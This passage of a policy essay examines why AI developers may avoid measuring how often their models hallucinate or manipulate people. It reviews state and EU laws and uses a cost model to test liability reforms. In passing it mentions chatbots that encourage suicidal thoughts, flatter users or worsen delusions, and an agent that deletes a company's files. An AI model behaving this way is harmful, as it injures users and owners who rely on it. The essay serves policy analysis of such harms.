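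Finally, people may think a model is safe because it has passed a test. No realistic test can rule out very rare harms. But Wagner distinguishes questions that science can't answer from those that nobody has paid to answer, and notes that one or two basic tests may be enough for an initial screening. Regulators can limit false reassurance by requiring developers to publish the highest failure rate consistent with their results. After 300 tests without a failure, that rate would be about 1%.

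## What AI laws now require, and other ways to change the incentive

None of the main American AI laws requires a developer to find out how often its model hallucinates or manipulates people. Three states regulate the largest developers, but their laws cover only catastrophes. California also requires companion chatbot companies to count how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how often their chatbots fail those users. European rules come closer to requiring developers to measure failure rates, at least for manipulation.

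### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only catastrophic risk, which AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 suicides, each in a separate conversation, would fall outside this definition.

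Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. They must then publish summaries of the assessments they carried out under it. The law requires them to measure but lets them decide what to measure and how, so a company that promises a weak test and runs it has complied. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that has found nothing alarming can more easily claim good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "a very light-touch approach". Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

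New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an overhauled version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer can be fined if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In the worked example, the developer saves $7 million by not testing, so even a guaranteed $3 million fine would not change its decision.

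New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements that serve the law's purpose. It might use this power to ask for failure rates, but the power does not clearly extend to ordering tests. Earlier drafts of the law included third-party audits, but lawmakers dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and bans developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories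 in Gujarat did, and can hire a more lenient one the following year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, but it doesn't have to test the model. If the framework never mentions hallucination, a developer can pass a thorough audit without knowing its model's hallucination rate. Lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and what audits should include, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

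All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovering one. In New York and Illinois, the limit is 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the report by avoiding confirmation. But a developer that doesn't monitor its model may never learn enough for the deadline to apply.

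### A count of referrals instead of failures

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also file an annual report on their protocols and the number of referrals, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

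The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", the closest any of these state laws comes to requiring measurement of everyday harm. But these methods measure users' state of mind, not the chatbot's answers. An operator could report 50,000 referrals without knowing how many of those users' suicidal thoughts its chatbot went on to encourage. A chatbot that misses most signs of suicidal thoughts would also make fewer referrals, so it might look safer.

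The July 2025 version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits and an annual count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Neither requirement is in the final law. The count would have been a crude measure, because asking someone directly whether they are suicidal can be the right thing to do, but it would have made operators look at what their chatbots said.

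A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, and including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It argued that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts, so they presumably already counted how often they detected them. It thought audits were worth the cost because they would stop companies from "grading their own homework". The committee's point about existing systems is convincing for a count of users in crisis but weaker for a count of bad answers, which takes a separate test.

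### Europe's duty to assess manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers that follow the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and keep reducing it until it is acceptable.

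The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, using methods that are at least state of the art unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. This makes it harder for developers to choose an uninformative test, especially now that Google DeepMind has published its methods for studying manipulation. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

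A developer can meet these requirements and still not know how often its chatbot manipulates ordinary customers. The code mainly covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Hallucination is not one of the four risks, though developers must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They report much of what they find to the EU's AI Office rather than the public.

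OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, easily enough to change the decision in the worked example.

| Law | Must measure | Must disclose | Must report incidents | Must have an audit | Must find its rate of hallucination or manipulation |
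|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by its own methods | Framework and summaries of results | Yes | No | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, by its own methods | Framework and summaries of results | Yes | No | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, by its own methods | Framework, summaries and audit report | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Neither |
| California SB 243 | Users' suicidal thoughts | Protocols and number of referrals | No | No | Neither |
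| EU AI Act, following the code | Systemic risks, including manipulation | Mostly to the AI Office | Yes | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Must assess manipulation, but not its rate in ordinary use |

### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate advanced AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

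The new regulator's choice of evaluations would largely determine whether a developer had to measure hallucination or manipulation under any of these. A regulator worried about weapons and hacking might never require developers to measure either.

Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Licensing might keep out incompetent auditors, but under the federal draft developers would still hire their own auditors.

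### Seven cases in the cost model

Lawmakers and courts could also change what a developer gains by not knowing. In the worked example, a test costs $1 million, the chance of a flaw is 30%, and a fix costs $40 million. The developer's liability for a flaw is $20 million if it didn't know (*U*) and $100 million if it did (*K*). The table shows how several changes would affect its decision.

| Change (in $ million) | Expected cost with test | Expected cost without test | What the developer does |
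|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6 | Doesn't test |
| Extra damages for failing to investigate (*U* = 45) | 13 | 13.5 | Tests and fixes |
| Strict liability, but victims can prove the cause only half the time (*U* = 40, *K* = 80) | 13 | 12 | Doesn't test |
| Legal protection for test results (*K* = 15) | 5.5 | 6 | Tests but ships the flaw |
| The same protection, only for developers that fix the flaw | 13 | 6 | Doesn't test |
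| Immunity for publishing a safety protocol (*U* = 0) | 13 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| Outsiders find 30% of flaws (*U* = 44) | 13 | 13.2 | Tests and fixes |

### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay additional damages if they fail to investigate their models' risks or to hire independent evaluators. In the example, these damages would have to raise *U* by more than $23.3 million. If juries awarded them in only one case in three, each award would have to exceed $70 million.

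The difficulty is that after any injury, a lawyer can describe a test that would have revealed the danger, but no developer can run every possible test. Developers might run hundreds of pointless evaluations just to show that they had tried. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the extra damages to harms that the developer had been warned about or that had a standard test. But these limits would also protect a developer that was the first to cause a new kind of harm and never tested for it.

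Rane's presumption against untested AI systems would make it easier for victims to win. Suppose *U* is $20 million because victims have a one-in-three chance of winning $60 million. The developer would then test if the presumption raised that chance above about 72%. Rane would also require a review before anyone used a tested model for a new purpose. That would matter for companion apps, which often run on models that another company tested mainly as assistants.

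Rane asks only for a representative sample of real uses, which addresses the objection that nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot on everything people will use it for. A developer with a chatbot already on sale has such a sample. OpenAI used past conversations this way to forecast how GPT-5.6 would behave. A start-up with no users could not do the same, so it would face the presumption at launch however careful it had been.

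Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. Weil thinks negligence law fails when a model does something that no known precaution would have prevented, because a court cannot identify a careless act. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be careless.

Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the model caused their injury. With $80 million of harm, the developer in the example tests only if victims can prove this more than about 54% of the time. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, expect that tracing harm to a particular AI system will generally be feasible. This seems right for an agent that deletes a company's files. Causation is harder to prove for a suicide, because people will dispute what role the conversation played even if a record of it survives.

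In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Europe is about to try a version of strict liability through a new EU directive that makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software, including AI. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. This rule doesn't help much against a developer that never measured anything, because it has no results to hand over. But a court can also presume a defect or a causal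 link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This second presumption raises *U* even when the developer has no results.

Higher liability could also give insurers a reason to demand failure rates. Weil and Arnold point out that a company with no liability has no reason to insure against it, so requiring insurance would achieve little by itself. They also doubt that transparency alone would achieve much. Scientists have understood climate change reasonably well for decades, but that knowledge has not made fossil fuel companies pay for the damage.

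### Protecting companies that test

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of testing instead of punishing ignorance. They could create a privilege that keeps the results of internal safety tests out of court, or a safe harbour that limits the liability of companies that test.

If protection lowered *K* from $100 million to $15 million, the developer would test, because testing would cost it $5.5 million and not testing $6 million. But it would still ship the flawed model, because a fix costs $40 million and the liability is only $15 million. Society would be $1 million worse off than before, because the harm would be the same and the developer would also have paid for the test. Protection would have to lower *K* below about $16.7 million to make the developer test at all, so a company that knew about the flaw would have to pay less than one that didn't.

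In the example, protecting only companies that fix what they find doesn't help before launch, because a developer that fixes the flaw already escapes liability. It would still rather not test, and so avoid the $40 million fix. A duty to fix would therefore have to come with a duty to test or a higher *U*.

After a model launches, legal protection conditional on prompt repair can encourage testing. In the earlier example of a model already on sale, testing cost the developer $19 million and not testing cost $18 million, because a record of the flaw would have added $20 million to what it owed for past injuries. If developers that made prompt repairs could keep the record out of lawsuits over those injuries, testing would cost only $13 million, so the developer would test and fix the flaw.

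The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered something similar since the 1990s. It waives most of the fine for companies that find, report and quickly correct their own violations. It has opposed state laws that keep companies' environmental audits secret.

Such a privilege would deprive people the model has already injured of their best evidence. One possible compromise is to follow a 2005 US law on medical errors, which lets hospitals analyse their mistakes with outside safety organisations and keep the analysis out of court, while patients can still obtain the original medical records. An AI privilege could likewise protect the developer's study of its model's failure rate but not the conversations themselves, which the victims' own experts could examine.

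A badly designed safe harbour would make matters worse. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that found a flaw and shipped the model anyway might well count as reckless, so its liability could remain at $100 million. A developer that published both documents but never ran the test that would have revealed the flaw could owe nothing. The bill would therefore widen the gap between *U* and *K*.

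Under the same bill, a developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed similar routes in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, but as ways to comply with state regulation rather than protection from lawsuits. Weil and Arnold oppose trading liability for light measures such as transparency and third-party verification. They call such a trade historically unusual and think companies would stop taking precautions that the law didn't specifically require. Kierans and colleagues are more open to limiting liability, but only for developers that pass a safety certification.

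### Taking the decision away from the developer

If a government agency tests the model, the developer can't choose to stay ignorant. In the example, if the agency found the flaw, the developer would have to choose between a $40 million fix and $100 million in liability, so it would fix the model. Society's expected cost would fall from $24 million to $13 million. But the agency needs skilled staff and access to the model. It may also have other priorities, such as testing whether a model can help build a weapon, and spend little time on whether the model flatters people.

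Outside researchers have different priorities and could study harms that neither the developer nor the government had thought of. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. A similar right to request data about chatbots would make it riskier for developers to stay ignorant. Suppose that when outsiders find a flaw, the developer pays the full $100 million, because plaintiffs get the evidence that a test would have produced. The developer will then run its own test if it thinks outsiders have more than about a 29% chance of finding the flaw.

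The main objection to sharing chatbot conversations with researchers is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on a social network. Researchers could work inside a secure facility, send their grading software to the developer instead of receiving the conversations, and take away only totals. This would protect users better than handing over transcripts, but researchers would find it harder to notice kinds of failure they weren't looking for.

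Whistleblowers can reveal a test that managers cancelled or a result they hid, but not a failure rate that nobody measured. California lets protected employees sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois goes furthest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, because large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. These requirements make it harder for executives to avoid learning what their staff know.

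However, the Illinois law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot worsens delusions may not qualify. Companies might also respond to whistleblower laws by letting fewer people see sensitive findings, as Meta did after the 2021 leak.

Lange's duty to monitor users in aggregate deals with ignorance most directly, because not knowing would itself be a breach. The developer would need to look for gradual changes in users as well as sudden crises, and to decide in advance who must act when it finds a problem. The duty would be more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool, since a companion app encourages more reliance. But it would also cover a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information.

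In the cost model, the developer would test if it expected to pay more than $7 million for not monitoring. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 each. If a breach of Lange's duty to monitor carried the same minimum, 7,000 successful claims would reach that amount. But a developer could breach this duty without injuring anyone, so legislators would have to decide whether to let uninjured users sue or leave enforcement to a regulator.

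Monitoring users creates privacy risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators checking for suicidal thoughts may have to analyse and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. A law could let developers keep only the totals and ban them from using what they learn for advertising or to increase engagement. Such a law would be hard to enforce, because the data that shows which users are becoming dependent on a chatbot also shows which are most likely to keep paying for it.

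Lange's framework doesn't necessarily cover models that people download and run themselves, since the developer can't see those conversations. A developer could therefore avoid the duty by publishing its model's weights. When another company hosts the model, Lange would place the duty on whoever controls the monitoring. If a user runs it at home, nobody can measure the failure rate.
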